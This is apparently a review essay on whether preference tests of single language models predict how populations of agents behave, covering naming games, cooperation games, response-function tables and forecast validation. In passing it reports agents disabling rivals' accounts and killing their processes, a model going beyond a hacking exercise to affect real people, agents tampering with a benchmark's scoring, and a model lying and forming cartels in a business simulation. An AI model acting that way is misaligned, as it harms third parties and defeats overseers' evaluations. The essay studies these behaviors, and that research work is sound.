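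When the population had seven or eight agents, who met in randomly drawn groups of six, imitation favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, a model that almost always contributed exactly its fair share. Agents in successful groups could now outearn agents in failed ones, so contributing was no longer always a disadvantage. At low risk, Qwen still spread. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how many agents share one resource and how many groups there are, since the two numbers can have opposite effects.

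### Almost cooperative

Even without selection, similar levels of cooperation led to very different outcomes in this game. When copies of one model played together, Gemini agents contributed 20 units on average and Qwen agents about 18. Gemini groups always reached the target, while Qwen groups reached it in 2% of games. Most Qwen agents contributed their share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

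High contributions didn't always reflect concern for the group. When there was no risk of loss, contributing helped nobody, yet four of the five models still contributed. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18 units under a neutral prompt and 0.3 when Huynh and colleagues added that only its own payoff mattered. Grok 4.20 contributed almost everything under both prompts.

Huynh and colleagues came closer than most to measuring the agent separately from the game. In calls that had no effect on play, they asked whether contributing 2 every round and reaching the target earns more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk rose, but they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. The question measured the models' knowledge of payoffs, not their preferences, and a very cautious agent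 could answer correctly and still contribute at low risk. So the answers predicted contributions poorly, but this doesn't show that measured preferences would have done so too.

### Inferring a strategy from play

Another approach is to infer an agent's strategy from its play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* trained classifiers on simulated prisoner's dilemmas between four textbook strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat (the reciprocator above), and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last choice after a good result and otherwise switches. It then used the best classifier to label the play of language models.

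The language of the prompt affected how the models played, sometimes as much as the choice of model did. The researchers also considered whether being the first or second player could bias an agent's play. If it does, two copies of one model may play differently even in a game that gives both the same options and payoffs.

These labels describe behavior during interaction, so they don't test whether a solo preference predicts that behavior. They also may not carry over to another population, because tit-for-tat and always cooperate produce the same moves among cooperators. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* let 50 GPT-4o agents evolve their strategies over 100 generations in English, French and Hindi. Cooperation lasted in all three languages, but its stability depended on the language and on who interacted with whom.

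### Egoists and altruists

Some researchers describe models as egoistic or altruistic after watching them in a large group. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) placed 225 agents in nine residential blocks with room for 50 each. Residents are happiest in a half-full block, and they are happier in one slightly more than half full than in one slightly less.

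An agent can gain from a move that lowers total utility. Suppose one block has 20 residents and another has 30. An agent that moves from the first to the second raises its own utility from 0.80 to 0.88, but every other resident of the two blocks loses a little, and total utility in the two blocks falls by 1.28.

OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini mostly made moves that benefited themselves, but became more altruistic when agents could post on a shared message board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's models put the group first even when this left them worse off. Li and colleagues call this an inherent difference between models. But the prompt told agents to consider both their own utility and the group's, so some of the difference could come from how the models interpreted that instruction. Li and colleagues also inferred these tendencies from the same simulation whose outcome the tendencies are supposed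 to explain, so predicting the outcome would require first measuring them in a different setting.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, also found large differences between models. They had nine open-weight models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 625 agents on a grid and four neighbors each. Cooperation varied widely between models although the incentives were the same. With Llama 4, the model closest to human results, agents cooperated 29% of the time on average, compared with 37% for people. Cooperation rates also varied much less among Llama 4 agents than among people, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points against 17. The study compared model populations with human ones and didn't measure any model's preferences separately.

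### Everyone wants to go to the same bar

Agents can get in one another's way even if none of them is selfish. In the El Farol problem, people enjoy a bar only if no more than 60% of them go. If everyone has the same preferences, information and decision rule, either all of them go and the bar is crowded, or none go and it is empty. Deciding at random helps only partly, because if each of 20 people has a 60% chance of going, more than 12 turn up on about 42% of evenings.

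In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents moved one step at a time, kept short memories and sent messages to others nearby. The prompt gave them no task and didn't include the number of agents in the bar. Agents inside the bar learned only whether it was comfortable or too crowded.

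Most agents headed for the bar anyway. In all ten runs, the number inside tended to settle slightly above 12, so most agents ended up in an uncomfortably crowded bar. Agents did react to the crowding: those inside chose to stay put 77% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42% when it was crowded, while those outside stayed put 39% of the time when it was comfortable and 81% when it was crowded. These reactions kept all 20 from crowding in but didn't bring the number down to the comfortable level.

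A lone agent would never find this bar crowded, so a solo test could show that it likes to go there without revealing the crowding problem. Takata and colleagues didn't run such a test. Their agents started with the same model and no memories, and differed only in where they stood and what they had experienced.

When agents' situations are more alike, the crowding can be much worse. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Frequent requests make sense for a single agent but don't help when every agent makes them. Agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma also all defected at the same time, even though they could communicate, and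 this cut their rewards. These observations, too, are of groups, with no individually measured preferences to compare them with.

### The early experiments and what followed

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a game in which a donor decides how much to give and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors saw how recipients had behaved before, and no two agents met twice. The richest half survived each generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. After ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had cooperated most successfully, followed by groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Results also differed between runs of the same model, depending on which strategies the first agents happened to write.

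Vallinder and Hughes did not measure individual preferences, and selection may not explain their result. As *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out, the model writes each new generation's strategies. If it tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, cooperation will rise even if generous agents earn no more than others. The newer study therefore adds a neutral condition for comparison.

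The other experiment is GovSim, by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, in which agents harvest from a shared stock such as fish in a lake. The stock starts at 100 units, doubles after each harvest up to that limit, and collapses if it falls below 5. The group can therefore take 50 units a round indefinitely. Few models preserved the stock, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. An agent that prefers to preserve the stock can still destroy it if it can't work out how much is safe to take.

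The original agents also had help from discussing their harvests between rounds, and GovSim includes a hint about what would happen if everyone took as much as the agent was about to take. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removed both because they supply some of the reasoning that the game is supposed to test. Newer models still have trouble with related games. In one condition of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), average run length ranged from 2.8 rounds with Qwen 3.5 Flash to 10.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither GovSim nor these successors compared a group's harvest with a preference measured on a lone agent.

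### From one group to another

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested whether cooperation measured in one group predicts what a different group does. The researchers had copies of 41 open-weight models play six games in groups of ten and recorded how cooperative each model was in each game. They then formed teams from the same models. Each team shared a budget while it analyzed data and wrote a scientific report.

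In one game, players draw on a shared pool to improve their own work. Models that drew more wrote reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality, even after Kumar and colleagues adjusted for model size and general ability. Other games gave mixed results. Models that made more effort in a game where the weakest player determines everyone's payoff wrote slightly more accurate reports, but these were less complete and of lower quality.

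The evidence is limited because the 3,473 combinations of model and test condition include only 41 sets of game scores. Each model's scores are the same in all of its conditions. Two of the games are nearly identical, except that players in one can punish each other for taking too much. Taking more in the game without punishment predicted much higher report quality, but taking more in the game with punishment predicted much lower quality. This may reflect a real difference in how models respond to punishment, but opposite results can also appear when two scores are so similar that a regression can't separate their effects.

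The scores also came from agents that were already interacting, so the study tests whether one group's behavior predicts another's. Kumar and colleagues didn't check whether a lone agent's choices would have predicted the reports as well.

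## What can be measured on one model that does predict the population?

A researcher can learn how a model reacts to a group without building one, by showing a single agent an invented history. If she covers every history that could arise, she can combine the agent's answers into a forecast for the whole population. Flint and colleagues used this method to get their results on amplified, created and reversed biases.

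### A table of reactions

Their procedure for two words and a memory of five meetings has five steps:

1. Write one possible history into the naming game's usual prompt.
2. Read the probability the model gives to each of the two words at the point where its answer begins, and rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Repeat this for every possible history and store the results in a table.
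4. Simulate the naming game, but instead of asking the model, look up each agent's history in the table and pick its word at random with the stored probabilities.
5. Run some populations with the real model and compare the results.

The simulation takes much less computing than a direct run. A direct run with 1,000 agents needs 2,000 answers for every round of 1,000 meetings, while the table needs only one prompt per history, regardless of how many agents or runs are simulated.

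Flint and colleagues checked the stored probabilities for Phi-4 with "his" and "her" by asking the model for 1,000 ordinary answers to each of 64 histories. The answers to four of the histories differed from the stored probabilities at the 5% significance level, about as many as chance would produce, and the favored word was the same in all four. Simulated and direct populations of several sizes also agreed closely for three combinations of model and word pair, including the reversal from "straight" to "gay" in Llama 3.1.

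This agreement is less surprising than it may seem, because a direct run consists of the same model answering the same prompts. The simulation could go wrong only if the stored probabilities were inaccurate or something outside the history affected the answers. It is still a real forecast of a population from measurements on one model, since all the data came from single prompts. But those measurements cover much more than a preference. The usual solo test supplies only the table's entry for an empty history, while the other entries describe how the agent reacts to its history.

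### The equation for a very large population

For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replace the simulation with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory currently holds history *k*. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The term −x_k is there because every meeting changes an agent's memory, so agents with history *k* lose it at their next meeting. The double sum adds up all the ways to acquire history *k*. An agent with history *i* meets one with history *j* with probability x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then holds history *k*. P_k(i, j) is calculated from the table. For example, if history *k* results from both agents saying A, P_k(i, j) is the probability of A after history *i* times the probability of A after history *j*.

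The equation is easier to follow if agents remember only their last meeting. Suppose they always repeat a word that matched. After a mismatch, an agent that said A says it again with probability *r*, and an agent that said B switches to A with probability *s*. If Q is the probability that a randomly chosen agent names A next, the equation reduces to

dQ/dt = Q(1 − Q)(r + s − 1)

where *t* counts meetings per agent. At a fixed point nothing changes, which here requires Q to be 0 or 1 (unless *r* + *s* is exactly 1). If *r* + *s* is above 1, Q rises from any start until everyone says A. Suppose lone agents choose A only 30% of the time on their first move, but *r* and *s* are both 0.6. A's share then reaches half after about four meetings per agent and 99% after about 27. The agents' initial preference for B only delays the result.

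With a memory of five, researchers have to solve the equations numerically. Flint and colleagues found that the fixed points are nearly always full agreement on one word or the other. They then checked whether each is stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a few agents deviate. The calculations in their 2025 preprint include three kinds of result:

- Llama 3.1 with "White" and "African" has one stable outcome, agreement on "African".
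- For GPT-4o with the same words, agreement on either word is stable. Large populations that start with empty memories still end on "African", because that start lies among those that lead there.
- For Llama 3.1 with "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, so large populations keep using both words.

The stable fixed points therefore show which outcomes a large population can reach, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. The equation can't give the odds for three or ten agents, where chance matters, but simulations using the same table can.

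### When there are too many histories to ask about

A meeting between two agents with two words has four possible results, so there are four histories of length one, 16 of length two, and so on. With a memory of five, the total is

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

With ten words, a meeting has 100 possible results, so testing every possible memory of up to five meetings requires 10,101,010,101 prompts. Even with two words, a memory of up to ten meetings requires about 1.4 million.

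One way around this is to query the model only when an agent in the simulation reaches a new history, and then store the answer. The sample should include histories in proportion to how often agents reach them, because an even sample would mostly contain histories that never occur. It also has to cover early histories well, because the Llama 3.1 populations' preference for M came largely from agents that had failed in both of their first two meetings.

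Another way is to replace the history with a summary. De Marzo and colleagues used the majority's lead, which reduces a list of 50 opinions to one number. This worked because their agents had no memory and saw only the current opinions. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied agents with a memory and used each label's share of that memory as the summary. With three possible labels, a memory of 20 labels can be filled in about 3.5 billion ways, but there are only 231 possible combinations of shares. They tested 18 models in isolation on 66 of these combinations. The correlation between a label's share of the memory and the chance that a model repeated it was between 0.83 and 0.93. The order still mattered somewhat, because the models they analyzed in detail gave extra weight to the most recent label.

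A summary can also leave out too much. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, studied the minimal naming game with a language model as the listener, which answers yes or no to each word it hears. After a yes, both agents keep only that word, and after a no, the listener adds it to its list if it is new. The researchers summarize a model by how often it says yes to a word on its list (π) and to a word not on it (φ). In theory, a population moves toward agreement when

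3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

For Microsoft's Phi-3 at the lowest randomness setting, π was about 0.75 and φ about zero. The expression is then 1.25, which predicts agreement, but the agents still hadn't agreed after 175,000 interactions. At the highest setting, π was about 0.30 and φ about 0.04, which gives roughly −0.2, yet the agents agreed much faster. This is only a rough test because the rates change during a run. But De Nobili and colleagues also found that the two rates alone don't determine how fast agents agree. At the low setting, agents accumulated more than 30 words each, and neither rate reflects how many words an agent has stored. The researchers measured both rates during population runs, so they haven't shown that rates measured on a lone agent would predict what a population does.

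### Small pilot populations

A pilot run needs no table or summary, but its result may not hold at another population size. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat". Either word could win with eight agents, but with 800 a weak asymmetry made "Cat" win consistently. In Tanaka's theory, too, chance matters less as the population grows.

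A pilot can still show the direction of the bias if the researcher repeats it often enough. "African" had a 60% share among three GPT-4o agents, and at that share about 100 runs are needed to put the result two standard errors from an even split. Among ten agents its share was 72%, which requires only about 20 runs. Running pilots at several sizes is more informative than repeating the smallest one, because the trend across sizes shows which word will probably win in a large population.

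### Which predictor to use

The table lists the four kinds of predictor from the least to the most demanding.

| Predictor | What it requires | What it has forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Preference without any history | One prompt, asked many times | The winner, when the preference is overwhelming |
| That preference in a standard model where it never changes | The same prompt and a model of who meets whom | Amplified preferences, and Phi-4's results fairly well; no reversals |
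| Response function | A prompt for every history, or a good summary of the history | Winners, their frequency at each size, and reversals |
| Pilot runs | A working population, run many times | Results for the size and prompt tested |

The response function is the best choice for a setting simple enough to describe completely. It is the only one of the four that has predicted a reversal from measurements on single agents, and the same table works for any number of agents. The preference without history is still worth measuring because it takes little effort, but only an overwhelming preference justifies measuring nothing else.

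Pilot runs, unlike a response function, include influences the researcher didn't think of. She can therefore forecast from the table and check the forecast with a pilot at a size she can run. If the two disagree, something outside the recorded history is affecting the agents, and she shouldn't trust the table for a larger population.

### Mixed populations

When different models share a population, the outcome can depend on how firmly each model holds to a choice. Minegishi and colleagues built populations of 24 agents, eight from each of three models in the same family. They filled each model's memories with a different meaningless label, such as "fmhja", and let the agents talk until they agreed. In all seven families they tested, the strongest model's label won most often. In separate contests between two labels, Claude Opus 5 beat Haiku 4.5 in 39 of 48 runs and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini in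 32 of 48. When they mixed three models of similar size from different families, the shares were 39%, 36% and 25%, too close to show a clear leader.

No model had a reason to prefer its label, so measuring preferences would not have predicted the winner. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the result to how strongly a model exaggerates the majority in its memory. On their fitted curve, when 60% of the remembered labels are the same, the smallest Gemma 4 model repeats that label 72% of the time and the largest repeats it 77% of the time. Agents of the larger model therefore give up their label less easily.

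They estimated these strengths from the same runs whose winners the strengths explain, so this tests consistency and doesn't forecast the winners. They leave open whether one could measure the strengths outside the population, but their isolated queries about 66 memories are the right kind of data for trying.

Flint and colleagues' method would also extend naturally to mixed populations. Each agent would use its own model's table, and the equation would track a separate set of shares for each model. So far, they have simulated only populations in which every agent runs the same model.

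### Networks

In most real systems, agents don't meet at random. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reused the stored tables to simulate up to 100,000 agents on networks where each meets only its neighbors. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the word that usually won was the same as under random meetings.

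Both exceptions involve GPT-4o. When agents meet at random, populations of 5,000 or more always settle on "she" over "he". In a sparse network, where each agent has only four neighbors, they settle on "he" in 95% of runs with 10,000 agents and in every run with 100,000. The winning word also switches for the pair "tall" and "short". Large Llama 3.1 populations never agree on "young" or "old" when agents meet at random, but always do when each agent has four fixed neighbors.

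The model's reactions are the same in all these simulations, so a table of them from one agent can be used to simulate many networks. The equation can't be used this way because it assumes that an agent's history is unrelated to its partner's, and neighbors who meet repeatedly share part of their history. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbors before every meeting, the Llama agents again failed to agree. The researchers didn't check the network results against live models.

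### Conversation, tools and new prompts

No table can list every message that an agent might receive when agents write freely. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a forecaster can ignore the wording of the messages. They ran about 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents that had different personas. Over eight rounds, the agents sent one another short arguments about a math problem or a political statement and voted again. The researchers fitted a formula in which an agent's next vote depends on its own leaning and its neighbors' votes, with different weights for neighbors labelled friendly and unfriendly.

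Starting from the votes before any discussion, the formula predicted later votes on new questions with a score of 61% to 77%, where guessing gets 50%. The closest thing here to a solo measurement is a prediction that every agent keeps its first vote, which scored 53% to 65%. The scoring puts that prediction at a disadvantage, because it gives changed votes as much weight as unchanged ones although most votes didn't change. In a mixed population of 32 GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 DeepSeek V4 Flash agents, the formula scored 70% on political statements and 67% on math.

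The formula was better at predicting how often each kind of group outcome occurred, such as a majority that switches sides. The predicted shares were off by about 3 percentage points on average for math and 5 for politics. Repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently, which limits how well any method can predict a single group's outcome. But El and colleagues fitted the formula to votes from interacting agents. To make it a measurement on one model, they would have to show lone agents prepared sets of messages and fit the weights to their answers.

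A change of prompt is easier to handle. The table is valid only for the prompt that produced it, but rebuilding it takes little compute when there are only two words and a short memory. Tools are harder, because an agent that can run programs also reacts to files, error messages and the results of its own commands. None of the response functions above come from agents with tools. For such agents, it may be more realistic to measure reactions to a few critical situations, as Vaid did by showing agents a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

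### Field data

Passaro and colleagues mention two populations outside simple games. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and together tampered with the scoring of a benchmark they were working on. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, hundreds of thousands of agents form communities with a steep hierarchy of who interacts with whom.

These observations show that large populations exist and that random meetings are a poor description of at least one of them. They don't test any of the four predictors, because nobody in either case compared what the agents did with an earlier measurement of the same models. To run such a test on Moltbook, a researcher would need to know which model and instructions each account uses and what it had read before posting. The researcher could then show the same material to a fresh copy of the model with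 the same instructions and check whether its replies match the account's.

### Steering a population

Someone who can forecast a population may also be able to steer it. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, propose steering it by calculating equilibria. They imagine agents that run social media accounts and decide how much to speak for each of several human groups. An agent gains from speaking for large groups, and loses from mixing groups that contradict each other and from resembling other accounts. At the calculated equilibrium, every agent may ignore some of the groups. A platform could prevent this by changing the rewards.

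Suppose there are four agents and two groups, one with 80% of the people and the other with 20%. If the other three agents speak only for the large group, the fourth gains 0.6 times the weight on audience size by joining them, and loses three times the weight on being different. So all four ignore the small group if the weight on audience size is more than five times the weight on being different. The penalty for contradictions doesn't affect this, because with two groups the formula gives it the same value however an agent divides its attention. If the platform rewarded difference more, it would be worthwhile for some agent to speak for the small group.

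The calculation assumes these utilities, so it can't show that real agents have them or respond to incentives as the equilibrium requires. They may not, since GPT-4 could predict its partner's alternation in the Battle of the Sexes but didn't adapt to it. One could test the proposal on a single agent by showing the agent feeds where other accounts crowd around the large group, and checking whether it moves to the small group when the rewards change.

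Passaro and colleagues used measured reactions to simulate a different kind of steering. They placed agents that never change their word in populations of 10,000 that had already agreed on the other word. On the most unequal network, these agents typically had to make up 3% of the population to overturn the agreement when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random positions and 35% when they held the least connected ones. These figures don't depend on assumed utilities, but they apply only to the naming game, and nobody has yet tried the intervention on a live population of that size.

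## What evidence does an alignment claim based on measured preferences need?

Most of the forecasts so far were about which word or opinion a population settles on. Developers who measure preferences for safety want to draw higher-stakes conclusions. Suppose a company plans to run 24 copies of a model to maintain its customer database. When an agent finds records that look like duplicates, it can ask an employee or delete them immediately, and every agent reads a shared log of what the others did. The company has measured the model's preferences and found that it strongly prefers to ask. What can the company conclude about the 24 agents?

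### Four claims

The company might want to say any of the following:

1. The model chooses to ask when someone offers it the two options.
2. It also asks when it works alone on other tasks.
3. Populations of its copies settle on asking when neither option starts ahead.
4. They settle on asking whichever option the majority starts with.

To show that the model chooses consistently, the company needs repeated choices with the options in both orders and the question in several wordings, with some choices held out of the fit. This evidence is easy to collect, and models usually do well on these tests. But the models Zhou and Ackerman tested chose very consistently between outcomes and still wrote no better when the reward was an outcome they preferred, so consistent choices don't show what a model will do in another task.

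To show that the agent acts the same way alone, the company has to hide the decision inside other work. It could put the duplicates in the middle of a longer job, in a fresh conversation, and count how often the agent asks the employee about them. In some of these jobs, asking should have a drawback, such as an hour's wait for the employee's reply.

Even a perfect record on jobs an agent does alone doesn't cover behavior that arises only between agents. Anthropic gave three copies of one model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents usually assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked out the others or the conflict was never resolved.

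To support a claim about populations, the company needs many independent runs at the population size it plans to use, or a response function measured on lone agents and checked against some runs. It also has to define a neutral start, because an empty log and a log split evenly between asking and deleting are different prompts that agents may react to differently. Good results from either start don't show what happens when most of the log records deletions, since Gemma's populations could settle on either side of the same question, depending on the starting split.

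The claim about every starting majority is true only if asking is the only state the population can settle into. If agents always become more likely to ask as more of the log shows asking, it may be enough to test the hardest start, a log in which everyone deleted. A large population that returns to asking from that log should do so from any other. This single test is not enough if agents sometimes react against a majority, as several of Weng and colleagues' models did after their peers had been wrong. It also doesn't cover agents that keep deleting whatever the others do, so the company would have to test those separately.

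If a population of agents asks before deleting records whatever its starting state, it also asks from a neutral one. But its agents may ask only because they copy a log full of questions, and a single agent with no log may delete the records without asking. If the company will sometimes run one agent alone, it should also test an agent on its own.

### What Anthropic reports about preferences

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models, a document describing the tests run on them, has a section on the preferences of Claude Opus 4. The researchers showed the model pairs of tasks, told it to complete the one it preferred, and computed Elo ratings for the tasks. They set zero at the average rating of the tasks that let the model opt out, such as "Do nothing". Ratings fell below zero for 87.2% of the harmful tasks and 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact.

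Because users rarely make harmful requests, Anthropic concluded that "most usage in deployment is aligned with Claude's revealed preferences". "Aligned" here means that people mostly ask for things the model would choose to do, not that the model does what people intend. The conclusion is about one copy answering one user, so testing the model alone gives the right kind of evidence, provided that the synthetic tasks resemble real requests. Anthropic also warns that many of the behaviors described in the same section are "sensitive to our training processes and deployment contexts".

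The same card reports that when researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts like "You have complete freedom", the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence in at least 90% of conversations. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of 200 such conversations, about 96 times each on average. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it had not trained the model to do it.

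The task ratings gave little reason to expect any of this. The model showed no consistent preference for any topic or type of task. It did like tasks that left it free to choose, but that preference doesn't predict what two copies will talk about. The result also depended on whether the copies could end the conversation, a condition that no preference test includes. When they could, they stopped after about seven turns, typically before anything spiritual came up.

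In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer describes the two copies as converging in "some sort of feedback loop". But a single model may already lean the same way. When Wang and colleagues let 20 mostly newer models write essays on any topic, another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and silence and stillness were among the popular themes. Free writing is closer to an open conversation than a choice between two tasks is, so it might be the better predictor. One could measure how much the second copy adds by letting a single copy continue its own text for 30 turns and comparing the result with the two-copy conversation.

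Later cards report more preference measurements. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, covers task preferences and how the model would trade off its own welfare against the values it was trained to have. According to *Task Preferences*, an outside summary, the researchers used 3,600 synthetic tasks, and this was the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that involve complexity and autonomous exploration. Its preferences also correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model compared, whereas Claude Opus 4 had slightly preferred easy tasks. A measurement of one version may therefore not hold for the next. By November 2026 these assessments had become routine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found "few surprises" in the one for Claude Mythos 5.2.

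### What the safety claims rest on

Anthropic presents its tests of models' preferences as research on the models' welfare and bases its claims about alignment on other tests. For example, in June 2026 it announced that an automated assessment had found the level of misaligned behavior in Claude Mythos 5 to be "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8".

The UK AI Security Institute then gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organizations. Both results can be correct, because "low" doesn't mean zero and the institute had switched on internet access and tested the model without its usual cyber safeguards. But nobody could have derived that rate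 from an average over other settings.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It did so because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, according to its card for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, kept the estimate at "low".

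The hacking exercise also partly tested a population, although the institute had set out to test agents one at a time. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. The 43 runs may therefore contain less information than 43 independent observations would.

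### Who tests populations?

Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation found few population tests in system cards as of August 2026. He lists some basic tests of what agents can do together in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds after Anthropic had trained it to withstand hostile agents and to do business. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

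Mowshowitz titles one section of the November card for Mythos 5.2 "The Anti-Swarm", so Anthropic may now report more on groups than it did when Anderson wrote.

Outside its system cards, Anthropic has published more about groups of agents. In one experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared pointed to the worse option, and each agent also held facts that the others didn't have. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A lone agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The comparison favors the lone agent, since the groups first had to pool their facts, but deployed agents often have to do that too.

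Mythos 5 also did best in the conflict over programming languages, where 98% of its 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. But the same model went out of bounds in a fifth of the institute's runs. Good behavior in one population is no more certain to carry over to another setting than the good behavior of a model acting alone.

There is little to compare from other developers. Wang and colleagues name only Anthropic's cards as reporting revealed preferences, and had to measure the models of nine other providers themselves. Anderson, who looked at system cards in general, names no population test specific to another company. Neither set out to search every document, so they may have missed such tests in other developers' reports. Other developers may also have run tests that they didn't publish.

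### How to test a forecast

The company with the database could run a validation study to test whether its solo measurements predict what a population does. Before starting any population, the researchers would write down the probability that a run ends with agents asking. They would also define that ending, for example as at least 22 of the 24 agents having asked in each of their last five decisions, and state how they would count runs that never settle. If they chose the definition afterwards, they could pick one that made the forecast look good.

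Researchers should base the forecast only on agents tested alone, some with an empty log and some with an invented one. If they use a population to estimate anything, they need to test the forecast on other populations.

Next, researchers have to vary the conditions. Three population sizes (6, 24 and 96 agents), five starting logs ranging from all asking to all deleting, and four wordings of the instructions make 60 conditions. Running each condition 20 times takes 1,200 runs, and if every agent makes ten decisions, the model has to produce 504,000 answers. This is manageable when each answer is one word but expensive when agents use tools for an hour. Researchers with a limited budget should run many wordings a few times each rather than one wording many times, because repetition only makes them more certain about that one prompt.

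The forecast then has to predict the same runs better than all the simple baselines described at the beginning, from a coin toss to another model's preferences.

### Sixteen runs out of twenty

Suppose the researchers test the company's planned setup in 20 runs of 24 agents each, and 16 runs end with the agents asking. The agents in a run react to one another, so each run counts as one outcome and the sample size is 20. The Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, then gives a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%. Treating the result as 384 successes among 480 independent agents would wrongly narrow the interval to 76% to 83%.

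The correct interval excludes a 50% rate, but it doesn't exclude a baseline of 65% or show whether the true rate is closer to 60% or 90%. Estimating a rate near 80% to within five percentage points would take about 250 runs.

If the researchers want to know what share of agents ask, rather than how runs end, the sample can be effectively larger than 20. For *R* runs with *n* agents each, survey statisticians use

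effective sample = R × n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how much more alike two agents in the same run are than two agents from different runs. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if everyone in a run does the same thing. For 20 runs of 24 agents, the effective sample is 480 when ρ is 0, about 38 when ρ is 0.5, and 20 when ρ is 1. Populations that reach full agreement are at the last of these.

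Counting correct forecasts isn't enough either, because it ignores how confident the forecasts were. Anyone who thought asking was the likelier outcome was right in the same 16 runs, whether they gave it a probability of 60% or 100%. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, accounts for that confidence. It is the average, across runs, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

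| Stated probability of asking | Brier score over the 20 runs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 80% | 0.160 |
| 95% | 0.183 |
| 100% | 0.200 |

The most confident forecaster scores worse than the one who said 80%, because the scoring heavily penalizes high confidence in the four runs that went the other way. With so few runs, the difference in score between the 80% and 95% forecasts could still be luck, so the researchers should compare scores across all 60 conditions.

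A small number of runs without a failure is weak evidence that a dangerous outcome is rare. If all 20 runs had ended with the agents asking, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

### When solo measurements are enough

A developer could object that most of this evidence is unnecessary because many copies of a model never read what another copy wrote. Wang and colleagues found that models strongly avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect is 310 Elo points, which means that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer about 14% of the time. That preference may directly affect a person who asks an assistant for a frank opinion, and a population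 test would add nothing.

Solo tests are also enough to reject a model. If it deletes the records when it works alone, a company has no good reason to expect a group of copies to leave them alone. Strong preferences can also hold against a majority, as Gemma's did on renewable energy and Claude Opus 5.5's did when its teammates cheated.

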